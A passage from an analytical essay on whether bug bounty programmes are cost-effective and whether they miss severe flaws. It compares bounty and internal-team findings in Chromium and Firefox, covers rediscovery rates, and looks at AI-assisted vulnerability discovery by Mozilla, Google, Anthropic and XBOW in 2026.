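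Chrome's programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. Finifter and colleagues estimated that a developer on a browser security team costs around $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50 per cent overheads. For roughly the cost of one such employee, Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, more than the 263 flaws its most prolific internal researcher found. Finifter and colleagues warned that the balance might differ for other software and expected bounties to work best for well-known projects.

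Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, made a similar comparison using data from December 2018 and January 2019. The average HackerOne programme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year. They estimated that an additional software engineer would cost $65,133 in the first year, so the average programme cost more than one engineer but less than two. For that money, an organisation could expect 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical.

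The result depends heavily on which employee the researchers choose. Walshe and Simpson used the average salary of a software engineer in London plus the cost of recruitment. By that measure, the Chrome and Firefox programmes each cost about as much as three or four engineers, although Finifter and colleagues had compared each with one employee. The average HackerOne programme cost just over half as much as a browser security developer at $150,000 a year.

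The estimate of 13 critical flaws is also uncertain. Walshe and Simpson took the proportion of critical flaws from 3,000 recently disclosed reports and applied it to the average programme. Critical flaws in those reports earned $7,924 on average, so 13 would cost about $103,000, more than the average programme spent in total. The typical programme must have found fewer critical flaws than that or paid much less for them.

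Payments could well be lower. HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* put the average bounty for a critical flaw at $3,384, so 13 would cost about $44,000. HackerOne called this an "incredibly low price" for blocking a flaw that might otherwise lead to a data breach. If a breach would cost a company $1 million, for example, paying $3,384 to prevent it is worthwhile if the chance of a breach through that flaw is above about 0.34 per cent. But the company gains nothing from the payment if its internal team would have fixed the flaw before an attacker found it.

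Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large dataset using instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause and effect from other differences between programmes. Their results support the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked at HackerOne, and because the data are private, other researchers can't easily check the result.

Bounty payments are also only part of the cost. Meta received around 13,000 submissions in 2025 and paid over $4 million for almost 800 valid ones, or about $5,000 each. Its staff also had to deal with the other 12,200. If each of those took half an hour, that would be 6,100 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. An internal team creates less of this work, and engineers can also fix flaws and prevent new ones. Walshe and Simpson acknowledge that their comparison is of limited use without a measure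 of how productive engineers are, and they recommend using bounties alongside a company's other searches for flaws.

Bounty programmes save companies money partly because a hunter who finds nothing in a month earns nothing, while an employee would still be paid. Finifter and colleagues found that bounty work on the two browsers typically didn't bring in a full-time salary and that most recipients had earned just one reward. Critics say that paying only for findings also drives hunters away from deep flaws.

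### Where the two sides disagree

Even a small bounty is poor value if the internal team was about to find the flaw. Moussouris thinks that companies often pay outsiders for flaws their own staff could have found, while defenders of bounties think that outsiders find different ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) reports significant differences between the flaws that outsiders, internal teams and attackers found in Chromium and Firefox. It is still unclear whether hunters in Google's main bounty programme find different flaws from Google's own staff. According to Wang and colleagues, knowing this would also help a company decide whether to hire its best hunters.

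Critics suspect that the flaws bounty programmes leave behind are disproportionately severe, because hunters find the easy severe flaws first. Defenders expect a varied crowd to find some of the harder ones too. Severe flaws discovered later, in software that a bounty already covered, are more useful evidence than the number of reports, which cannot settle the question. However, the internal team will have missed those flaws too.

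People also disagree about whether companies can change what hunters look for. Critics emphasise that easy money attracts hunters. Chris Evans, who led security for Chrome, told Duo that Google successfully steered hunters with bonuses for creative research, careful analysis and well-written reports. Money isn't the only motive. In the study that Grossklags presented, a third of the HackerOne programmes paid nothing, yet they received 20 per cent of all contributions. But the programmes that paid received about twice as many contributions each, on average.

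Finally, the two sides interpret a decline in reports differently. Grossklags reported that most of the HackerOne programmes he tested were receiving fewer reports over time. He took this as a sign that their security was improving, since hunters could still earn money by finding flaws. But he, Maillart and their colleagues also found that new programmes draw hunters away from existing ones. In the six programmes that Walshe and Simpson plotted, however, reports kept arriving at a fairly steady rate after the initial rush. When reports do decline, a company needs to know how many people are still looking before it can tell whether few flaws remain.

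## How severe the reported flaws are, beside those that insiders and attackers find

Between a quarter and a third of the valid flaws that hunters report through HackerOne are of high or critical severity. HackerOne's *Hackers Report First Security Vulnerability to 77% of Customers Within 24 Hours* (2019) put the share at 25 per cent in the year to April 2019. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counted 23,700 such flaws among 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025, or about 28 per cent. Rice's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (April 2026) gave a share of 32 per cent, up from an earlier range of 26 to 28 per cent.

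The reports are also more varied than some critics suggest. Moussouris has said that most bounty reports concern cross-site scripting, but in the year to June 2025 it accounted for less than 16 per cent of valid reports on HackerOne. The averages below come from dividing total rewards by valid reports, some of which earned nothing:

| Kind of flaw | Valid reports | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13,197 | $635 |
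| Improper access control, which lets users do things they have no right to do | 8,787 | $1,001 |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | $584 |
| Misconfiguration | 6,105 | $445 |
| Insecure direct object reference, which opens other users' records to anyone who changes an ID in a request | 6,016 | $1,265 |
| Improper authentication, which lets someone pass as another user | 1,737 | $1,355 |

Reports of cross-site scripting fell by 14 per cent in a year. Reports of insecure direct object references and of misconfigurations grew fastest, each by 29 per cent. Bounties are high for the former and lowest for the latter. Neither kind of flaw necessarily takes much skill to find.

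Rice credits the recent rise in severity to hunters who use AI tools. He thinks they are reaching code that scanners and human reviewers had missed for years, and combining several lesser flaws into one serious attack. Combining flaws would raise the severe share even if hunters found the same flaws as before, because three low-severity reports would become one high-severity report. HackerOne has also changed its triage by having an AI system do the initial classification and validation, which may change how flaws are rated. On 21 April 2026, HackerOne published the same figures in a press release for a product that helps clients cope with the extra reports.

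Rice also reported that about 25 per cent of submissions were valid, exploitable flaws, a rate that had held steady while submissions rose by 76 per cent in a year. A quarter of the 46,947 submissions in March 2026 would be about 11,700 valid reports, but HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, an average of about 7,700 a month. March may have been exceptional, or fewer of its reports may have proved valid than Rice expected.

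### What a severity share leaves out

HackerOne's averages combine very different programmes. Its *8th Annual Hacker-Powered Security Report* found that programmes where more than 30 per cent of valid submissions were high or critical severity averaged 56 hunters each, while the others averaged 97. HackerOne recommends a select team of trusted hunters, but a small team may have a higher share of severe reports because it sends fewer minor ones.

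Suppose a programme with a few invited hunters receives 50 valid reports, 20 of them severe. It then opens to everyone and receives 150 valid reports, 30 of them severe. The share that are severe falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although the programme finds ten more severe flaws.

The share also leaves out flaws that nobody reports, so a programme could score well even if it found only the severe flaws that are easy to find. Generous rewards don't guarantee severe reports. Sophos, a security company whose own programme pays up to $80,000, warns in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that a bounty's results can skew towards lower-severity flaws.

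Severity ratings are also open to dispute. The organisation that pays for a report usually decides how severe the flaw is, and it has an interest in a low rating because it has to pay more if the rating is high. HackerOne has the opposite interest, because severe finds help it to sell bounties. Even analysts with no stake in the result often give the same flaw different CVSS scores. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*.

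Flaws with higher CVSS scores tend to earn larger bounties, but the relationship is weak. *Vulnerability Severity Scoring and Bounties* (Munaiah and Meneely, 2016) compared scores and bounties for 703 flaws in 24 products and found a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 means that both measures put the flaws in exactly the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. A flaw's CVSS rank therefore accounts for only about 12 per cent (0.34 squared) of the variation in its bounty rank.

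When CVSS scores and bounties disagreed, CVSS was more likely to underestimate the bounty than to overestimate it. Munaiah and Meneely compared the CVSS questions with published bounty rules to find out why. Unlike CVSS, the bounty rules explicitly mentioned running code and gaining extra privileges. A project's own maintainers also decide its bounties, whereas it is often unclear who produced a CVSS score.

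Munaiah and Meneely considered the weak correlation a cause for concern. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, though, since a bounty can also reflect the target and the quality of the report. A programme could still spend most of its money on flaws that CVSS rates as moderate. Comparing outsiders' finds with insiders' is therefore more reliable if the same organisation rates both by the same rules.

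### Outsiders and insiders in two browsers

Google and Mozilla each log outsiders' and insiders' reports of browser flaws in a single tracker, so the two groups' reports can be compared. Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium from September 2008 to September 2022, and 6,066 about Firefox from January 2012 to September 2022.

It was not always obvious who had found a flaw. For Chromium, the researchers first sorted reports by email address, counting those from Google's domains and from ClusterFuzz, its automated bug finder, as internal. They then searched the comments for phrases such as "originally reported by", because Google's staff sometimes logged flaws that outsiders had sent in privately. Some people had also been both insiders and outsiders. For example, one member of the Chrome security team left in 2013 and later earned bounties as an outsider.

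For Firefox, Atefi and colleagues started with the tags that Mozilla gives to external reports and bounty claims. They then read the comments and found that around 650 reports that appeared to come from Mozilla's staff actually came from outsiders. The tags alone would therefore have missed more than a third of the 1,837 external reports in the final count. The researchers say they could distinguish internal from external reports in 97 per cent of Firefox cases.

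The researchers identified duplicates from the status each tracker gives a report. If a duplicate pointed to another duplicate, they followed the links back to the original. They removed repeat reports by the same person and cases in which Mozilla had filed a new report only because the first was incomplete. They counted duplicates from different people as independent rediscoveries. There were 3,905 duplicates for Chromium and 1,262 for Firefox.

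Outsiders made 48 per cent of the Chromium reports and 30 per cent of the Firefox ones. Their reports were more likely than insiders' to concern stable releases, the versions that ordinary users run. In Chromium, 78.9 per cent of outsiders' reports did, compared with 50.1 per cent of insiders'. In Firefox, the shares were about 58 and 46 per cent.

Outsiders' and insiders' reports in Chromium had fairly similar severity ratings. Of the outsiders' reports, 45.3 per cent were of high severity, compared with 50 per cent of all rated reports. The insiders' share must therefore have been higher, at about 54 per cent if Google rated the same proportion of each group's reports. This difference gives the critics only limited support.

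Atefi and colleagues also say that external reports were more common than internal ones among critical flaws. Their Firefox figures are hard to reconcile with this. Critical flaws made up 25.8 per cent of outsiders' reports and the same share of all rated reports, so outsiders, who made less than a third of the reports, also made less than a third of the critical ones. Any advantage for outsiders must therefore be in Chromium, where only 309 reports, or 1.8 per cent of those with a rating, were critical. The figures also count reports rather than distinct flaws, so a critical flaw that three people reported counts three times.

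Insiders and outsiders differed more clearly in the kinds of flaw they found. In Chromium, insiders most often found memory buffer errors, in which the program reads or writes outside the block of memory reserved for it. Outsiders most often found expired pointers, which lead the program back to memory it has already released. Part of this difference comes from where each group looked, because buffer errors were the most common find for both groups when only stable releases are counted. In Firefox, outsiders reported the most flaws in the code that represents a page's contents, while insiders reported the most in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code.

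The researchers used chi-squared tests to check whether such differences could easily be due to chance. In both browsers, outsiders' and insiders' reports differed significantly in severity, release, component, kind of flaw and programming language (p < 0.001). In stable releases alone, the differences remained significant for every property the researchers could still compare. With thousands of reports, however, even small differences can be statistically significant.

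Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement internal teams. This is plausible, but a different mix of flaws doesn't prove that insiders would have missed the ones outsiders reported. Insiders might have found them a few months later. Measuring how often insiders and outsiders rediscover each other's finds would be a more direct test.

### The flaws that attackers used

To find out which flaws attackers had exploited, Atefi and colleagues started with a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They then searched the trackers' comments for phrases such as "exploited in the wild". They identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, and compared them with outsiders' reports:

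| | Outsiders' reports | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, high severity | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Chromium, affecting stable releases | 78.9% | 100% |
| Firefox, critical severity | 25.8% | 62.5% |
| Firefox, affecting stable releases | 57.5% | 88.9% |

The researchers suggest that programmes should encourage hunters to look for the kinds of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit.

The severity percentages for exploited flaws appear to be based on 25 of 35 rated flaws in Chromium and 10 of 16 in Firefox. These samples are small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 55 to 84 per cent for Chromium and about 39 to 82 per cent for Firefox. Both intervals lie above the outsiders' figures, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the gap could be much smaller or larger than the percentages suggest.

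The Firefox comparison has a bigger problem, because Mozilla rates exploited flaws as critical by definition. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) states that there is no technical difference between a high and a critical rating. Mozilla reserves "critical" for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using.

Mozilla may not have applied the rule throughout the period. According to Atefi and colleagues' yearly figures, 61 per cent of rated Firefox reports were critical in 2012, less than 3 per cent in 2020 and none in 2021, so the overall figure of 25.8 per cent averages very different years. The critical share of 62.5 per cent among exploited flaws was not unusual if most of them came from the early years, and may only reflect the rule if most came later. The Chromium comparison is more reliable, because between 42 and 62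 per cent of rated Chromium reports were of high severity in every year from 2010.

Even in Chromium, the comparison covers only the flaws that attackers chose to use and were caught using. An attacker who comes across a minor flaw will probably ignore it, but a hunter may be able to sell it. The exploited flaws would therefore be more severe on average even if hunters and attackers were equally good at finding severe flaws. Hunters can also report a much larger number of severe flaws even if these make up a smaller share of what they report. Outsiders reported thousands of high-severity flaws in Chromium, compared with the 25 or so that attackers are known to have used.

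Hunters and attackers were more alike in the kinds of flaw they concentrated on. Buffer errors were the most commonly exploited kind in both browsers, the most common kind in outsiders' Firefox reports, and a close second in their Chromium reports. Outsiders may have overlooked flaws in XPConnect, the part of Firefox that connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code. It had more exploited flaws than any other component, but outsiders rarely reported flaws in it. There were only 18 exploited flaws in total, though, so this lead could come from two or three cases.

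Results from browsers may not apply to other software. Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed) in 2025, and 48 per cent of them were in technology sold to businesses, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). The small survey by Hata and colleagues also suggested that people who hunt for browser bugs tend to search for longer than other hunters.

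### Flaws that more than one person found

Atefi and colleagues used rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws are to find. They compared stable releases with development releases, the early versions that mainly testers and hunters use:

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
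| Outsiders who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until the patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In Chromium, flaws in stable releases were about twice as likely to be rediscovered as flaws in other releases. But stable releases had six and a half times as many outside reporters, and their flaws stayed open six and a half times as long. If the flaws had been equally easy to find, the gap in rediscovery should have been much wider. In Firefox, flaws in stable releases were rediscovered less often, even though those releases had more outside reporters. However, the reporters also had less time to find the flaws before they were patched.

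The researchers infer that flaws in development releases are easier to find, and that testing before release removes many of the easy ones. However, the number of people who reported something is only a rough measure of effort, because it leaves out the internal team's searches and everyone who searched but found nothing.

These rates help show whether Siegel and Moussouris chose realistic figures for their model of attackers' stockpiles, which assumed that 9 per cent of finds overlap in young software and 0.8 per cent in hardened software. Stable browser releases are among the most heavily tested software in the world, yet their rediscovery rate was about 9 per cent. It would probably have been higher if patches hadn't removed flaws before more people could find them. The 0.8 per cent figure therefore looks too low for overlap among people who report flaws. It could still be right for overlap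 between these people and attackers, who may use different methods and look in different places.

Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rate in Chromium, and that critical and high-severity flaws had the highest rates in Firefox. One might expect severe flaws to have lower rates if they were hard to find, as the critics' case requires.

One explanation is that many critical flaws are easy to find. Another, suggested by Atefi and colleagues, is that higher rewards persuade more people to look for them. Rediscovery rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If 20 people each have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 9.5 per cent. That chance is almost the same if 100 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

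Google took 28 days on average to patch a critical Chromium flaw, compared with 38 days for high severity, 47 for moderate and 114 for low. Hunters rediscovered critical flaws more often even though they had the least time to do so, which suggests that these flaws were either much easier to find or attracted much more attention.

Low-severity flaws in Chromium were rediscovered more often than moderate and high-severity ones, and those in Firefox more often than moderate ones. Rewards probably don't explain this, because low-severity flaws earn hunters the least. Atefi and colleagues think these flaws may simply be easy to find, but hunters also had much longer to rediscover them.

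For Firefox, the link between severity and rediscovery may partly reflect timing. About 96 per cent of its critical reports date from 2012 to 2017, when duplicates made up about 23 per cent of all Firefox reports. From 2018 onwards, when Mozilla rated few flaws critical, duplicates fell to about 15 per cent. If Mozilla was already rating flaws critical because they were public, some duplicates may also have come from people who had heard about the flaws. Chromium's critical reports are spread more evenly over the years, so its result is stronger, although it comes from far fewer reports.

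Whichever explanation is right, some of the critical flaws were found by more than one person. This counts against the assumption in Gal-Or and colleagues' model that severe flaws are always out of reach for ordinary hunters. It doesn't prove that the remaining severe flaws are easy to find, because a flaw can only be rediscovered if someone has already reported it, and the hardest ones to find may never appear in the data.

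### When the second report arrives

Rediscoveries tend to come soon after the first report. For each day after that report, Atefi and colleagues calculated the share of still-unpatched flaws that someone reported again. This share would stay the same if the chance of rediscovery did not depend on how much time had already passed.

The chance of an unpatched flaw being reported again fell roughly as t^−0.70 in Chromium and t^−0.61 in Firefox, where t is the number of days since the first report. On these curves, the chance in Chromium is about a fifth of its day 1 level on day 10 and about 4 per cent on day 100. In Firefox, it is about a quarter on day 10 and about 6 per cent on day 100.

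The early cluster was strongest in Firefox's development releases, where the fitted chance of rediscovery fell from about 4 per cent in the first week to about 0.5 per cent in the tenth. For stable releases, it fell from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent over the same period.

Atefi and colleagues conclude that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. The long tail of the rediscovery curves supports the second claim. After the first few weeks, the chance of rediscovery declines so slowly that the process is almost memoryless. A severe flaw not found in those weeks could therefore remain undiscovered for years.

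The early cluster may also have formed because something, such as a new release or a newly published technique, sent several people to the same code at the same time. Easy flaws in the pool would not make the rate fall unless engineers also patched them sooner, because the researchers' calculation keeps a rediscovered flaw in the pool until it is patched. If a shared prompt did draw people to the code, the second discovery would be weaker evidence that the flaw was easy to find, since the second finder might not have looked there otherwise.

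Atefi and colleagues considered two explanations for the cluster in stable releases. One was that hunters might hold back flaws they found in development releases until the stable version came out, if flaws in stable releases earned higher rewards. They found no evidence of such a difference in either browser's reward rules. The other was that people may be most likely to find flaws soon after developers introduce them. Testing this would take further technical work, because their data record only when someone reported a flaw. Since some fairly easy flaws seem to survive until the stable release, they recommend giving hunters more reason to examine development versions.

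### Browser figures from 2026

The browser data end in 2022, before AI tools changed how both browsers' internal teams search for flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox. Outsiders had reported 41 of them, just under 10 per cent. Mozilla found most of the rest with a system it built around AI models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The system writes and runs test cases to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

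Outsiders' share fell because the internal team's output rose much faster than theirs. The 41 external flaws in April 2026 exceeded Mozilla's usual monthly total throughout 2025, when it fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month from all sources combined.

Mozilla published severity ratings for 271 of the flaws that its internal team found with AI, all of which it fixed in Firefox 150. It rated 80 of them moderate, 11 low and 180, or 66 per cent, high. That is a larger share than in 2021, when 51 per cent of all rated Firefox reports were high, so the internal team did not find only minor flaws. Mozilla gave no such breakdown for the 41 external flaws, so it is unclear whether they were more or less severe.

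A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone has demonstrated a working attack. Mozilla bases the rating on crash symptoms that usually indicate an exploitable flaw, and generally doesn't build the exploit. Many of the flaws AI found were ways out of the browser's sandbox, which confines the code that handles web pages. To use one, an attacker would first need a separate flaw to take over the confined code.

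The line between outsiders and insiders has also become less clear. Pesoli and colleagues report that in early 2026 Anthropic, an outside company, used an earlier model to find 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla built its own system after fixing the flaws Anthropic had sent. An internal team can adopt a successful tool within weeks, which weakens the argument from defenders of bounties that outsiders add variety because they use different tools.

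Google has had a similar surge. It credited its own staff and tools with a handful of flaws in each Chrome advisory in late March and early April 2026, and with 100 in the advisory of 5 May, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

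Google has changed its Chrome bounty to focus hunters on flaws that are "additive to what we are finding internally". It evidently expected many outside reports to overlap with its own findings. Google hasn't published a comparison of the flaws found by outside hunters and by its own staff, but researchers could make one from its release notes. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), for Chrome 151, covers 370 security fixes and gives the severity and the reporter for the flaws it lists. Google itself found the first critical flaw on the list.

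## Severe flaws that surfaced in software already covered by a bounty

In May 2026 Mozilla published details of two flaws that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. Its bounty opened in 2004, so hunters hoping to be paid could have looked for either flaw from the day it appeared. Mozilla's internal team found both with AI models.

Discoveries like these help the critics, because they reveal flaws that a programme failed to bring in while it was offering to pay. They are good evidence only if a bounty covered the software and the flaw had been there long enough for hunters to have a fair chance of finding it. A bounty covered the software in all of the following cases, but the age of the flaws is often unclear:

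| Flaws | Bounty | Reward | Age | Severity | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in Firefox's XSLT code | Yes, since 2004 | About $3,000 on average in an early study | 20 years | High | Mozilla, using AI |
| 271 fixed in Firefox 150 | Yes, since 2004 | As above | Mostly undated | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | Mozilla, using AI |
| One in libxslt, a library that Chrome used | Yes | Up to $250,000 for a full chain | In a library from 1999 | High | Arni Hardarson, an outside researcher |
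| Three that XBOW combined in Chrome | Yes | $250,000 paid | Undated | High for two of them | XBOW, using AI |
| Six fixed in Chrome 156 | Yes | None recorded | Undated | Critical | Anthropic (four), OpenAI (one), Google (one) |

XSLT is a language for turning structured documents into web pages. The Firefox reward is an average from the payments that Finifter and colleagues studied in 2013. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports Google's maximum of $250,000, which is for a full chain, meaning a set of flaws that together let an attacker go from a web page to control of the computer. A single flaw usually earns far less.

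### Old flaws in Firefox and Chrome

The two old Firefox flaws come from a sample of 12 reports that Mozilla released to show what its AI system was finding. Atefi and colleagues counted more than 400 outsiders who reported flaws in the browser's stable releases between 2012 and 2022, so hunters had not neglected it. One of the 12 flaws was in code that both internal and outside researchers had already tested heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of machine-made inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzers had missed another for years, although a very small test file could trigger it.

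Mozilla had not seen any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Critics of bounty programmes can cite this as support, since it suggests that the best hunters had the skill to find these flaws but not enough reason to spend the time. But there may also have been too few such hunters to examine so much code, whatever Mozilla paid them.

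Mozilla rated two-thirds of the 271 flaws as high severity. Before it published that breakdown, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* wrongly inferred that many were probably minor, because Mozilla's advisory listed more than 40 public identifiers and credited only three to Claude. Those three were for an earlier batch of flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Mozilla groups flaws found by its own team under shared identifiers. In Firefox 150, three shared identifiers covered 316 flaws.

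Mozilla didn't say when most of the 271 flaws were introduced. Some may be in recent code, and hunters can't fairly be blamed for missing a flaw that was only a few weeks old. So the 180 high-severity flaws are better evidence of what was left in Firefox in early 2026 than of what hunters had overlooked for years. That count is also a minimum, because Mozilla expects to find more.

An outside researcher found the libxslt flaw after attackers had. Arni Hardarson, who co-founded a security firm in Melbourne, reported it to Google without knowing that attackers were exploiting it. Google confirmed the exploitation in November 2026, according to Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* (2026). The article describes the flaw as dormant for 27 years, but that is the age of the library, and the flaw could be younger.

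Critics can say that attackers found the flaw first despite the bounty, while defenders can say that an outsider then found a flaw that they had stockpiled. Such finds are rare in hardened software under Siegel and Moussouris's model, but one case can't show how rare. Hardarson told Information Age that he chose Chrome because he wanted a tough target, which also fits badly with the calculation of hourly pay.

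This flaw and Firefox's 20-year-old one were both in code that handles XSLT, though in different browsers. Google had already announced in October 2025 that it planned to drop XSLT because such old and complex code is prone to memory errors, and it withdrew support on 17 November 2026. Removing a feature also removes its undiscovered flaws, which a bounty cannot do. This supports Guido's argument that some software needs redesigning more than another round of individual repairs.

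Google listed 353 security fixes in its Chrome 156 release notes of 20 October 2026, six of them for critical flaws. It had found only one of the six itself. It credited four to Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, who had help from Claude with at least one, and one to OpenAI's Codex Security. Google had been searching Chrome with its own AI tools for months by then, so these reports support the defenders' claim that outsiders find severe flaws that a strong internal team has missed.

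The six flaws are weaker evidence that bounties work, because the notes list no reward for any of them. AI companies have other reasons to search a famous browser, such as showing what their models can do. The flaws are also not good evidence that bounty hunters had failed. Google received all the reports between 3 and 15 October, and some of the flaws may have been in Chrome for only a short time.

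### The chain that XBOW sold to Google

Both sides of the dispute over whether bounty programmes miss severe flaws can cite an attack on Chrome that XBOW, a security firm that tests software with AI, built in August 2026. The attack combined three previously unknown flaws and could run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Google fixed the flaws and paid $250,000. XBOW says nobody used them against Chrome's users, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

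Critics can rightly point out that three flaws, at least two of them of high severity, were still in one of the most closely examined programs in the world, and defenders can rightly answer that the bounty brought them to Google before any attacker is known to have used them. The critics' point is weaker if the flaws were recent. XBOW demonstrated the attack on a beta version of Chrome, so hunters may have had little time to find some of them.

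Attackers were finding flaws in the same places. On 3 September Google fixed the flaw XBOW had found in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The same day, it patched another flaw there that attackers were already exploiting, the sixth such Chrome flaw of the year (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*).

XBOW built the chain in six days. AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, searched the source code, tested ideas and built the parts of the attack. The firm's researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which parts to join. The AI charges came to about $40,000 (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026, *Zero to Calc in Six Days*). Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the chain with the agents, estimates that before language models the work would have taken four people six to nine months.

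That is 24 to 36 person-months of work, so $250,000 comes to between about $6,900 and $10,400 a month for each person. Finifter and colleagues' old estimate of the cost of a browser security developer is $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month. On these figures, even Google's largest Chrome reward for a single report would not have covered the work, and the team would also have risked finding nothing. This supports the critics' explanation of why deep flaws remain.

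With AI, the reward was about six times the charges for the successful attempt, which suggests that finding deep flaws may be becoming better paid. But the whole effort took longer than six days. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. The published charges cover only the final campaign, so outsiders can't calculate the firm's profit.

The Hacker News reports that one version of the chain relied on a flaw Google turned out to know about already, which is direct evidence that outsiders and insiders find some of the same flaws. XBOW had prepared alternatives and replaced it, but a hunter without one might have lost the whole reward.

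The award also depended on showing what an attacker could do by combining the flaws. Earlier in the year, Google had cut its base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500 amid a flood of AI-written reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Three separate reports would have started at $1,500 in total, before any multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw. The award was the first of $250,000 for a full chain under rules that Google introduced in April 2026. Google had previously offered $250,128 for a way round one of Chrome's memory protections, according to SecurityWeek, as part of a set of larger rewards that Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* dates to August 2024.

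### Famous finds that don't test a bounty

Some of the best-known discoveries of 2026 don't count against bounties in the same way. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe flaws that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, two free operating systems, and in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. The flaws were 27, 17 and 16 years old, respectively. They don't establish that a bounty covered any of the three projects, so hunters may have had no financial reason to look.

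These cases still suggest that an old flaw may have lasted because few people looked in the right place, not because it was subtle. The FreeBSD flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that ran a particular file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues call it relatively straightforward, yet it survived for 17 years. They suggest that people skip some files on the assumption that "obviously someone would have checked that before".

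The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a borderline case. Android uses it, but in 2026 Google narrowed the focus of its Android bounty from the whole kernel to the components that Google maintains. According to Security Affairs, flaws elsewhere in the kernel now qualify only if someone proves they can be exploited on Android or on Google's devices. Mythos Preview found nearly a dozen ways to combine kernel flaws so that an ordinary user of a computer could take full control of it. Carlini and colleagues don't report whether these worked on Android devices, so it is unclear whether Google would have paid for them.

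Anthropic also used the model on closed-source browsers and operating systems. It followed the rules of each product's bounty, so bounties evidently covered these products. Its finds included ways to take full control of smartphones and desktop computers. Anthropic did not name the products because their makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

### Google's analysis of flaws found by AI

Individual cases can't show whether the flaws that hunters and other searchers leave behind are more severe than the ones they find. Google's threat researchers have compared much larger groups. In September 2026 they published an analysis of flaws disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026, separating those that AI had probably discovered from the rest. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the results:

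| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Rated low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Rated medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Rated higher, by subtraction | 3% | 3% |

The flaws AI found were about twice as likely as the others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance. The gap in risk ratings, which are Google's own and differ from CVSS scores, was smaller. AI's finds were more often rated medium than low risk, but the share rated higher was about the same in both groups.

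Google's researchers suggest that AI's finds may be more often severe because people mostly point AI tools at infrastructure and at code that guards sensitive privileges. This is a simpler explanation than AI finding the severe flaws that hunters had left, and an invented example shows that it could account for a large difference. Suppose that 60 per cent of flaws in such code allow remote code execution, compared with 20 per cent of flaws elsewhere, whoever finds them. If three-quarters of AI's finds but only 15 per cent of other finds come from the sensitive code, remote code execution will be possible with 50 per cent of AI's finds and 26 per cent of the others. The whole difference would then come from where people looked, with AI no better than anyone else at finding severe flaws in the same code.

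The same problem applies to the high share of severe flaws among the 271 in Firefox. Mozilla's team first asked its AI system to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, and the team still uses human judgement and automated signals to choose which files the system examines. A hunter given the same instructions might also have reported a larger share of severe flaws.

Public records also don't reliably show who found a flaw. They have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and Google's researchers think the records undercount them, partly because cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a public identifier. Mozilla's practice of putting a hundred or more flaws under one identifier could distort the count further.

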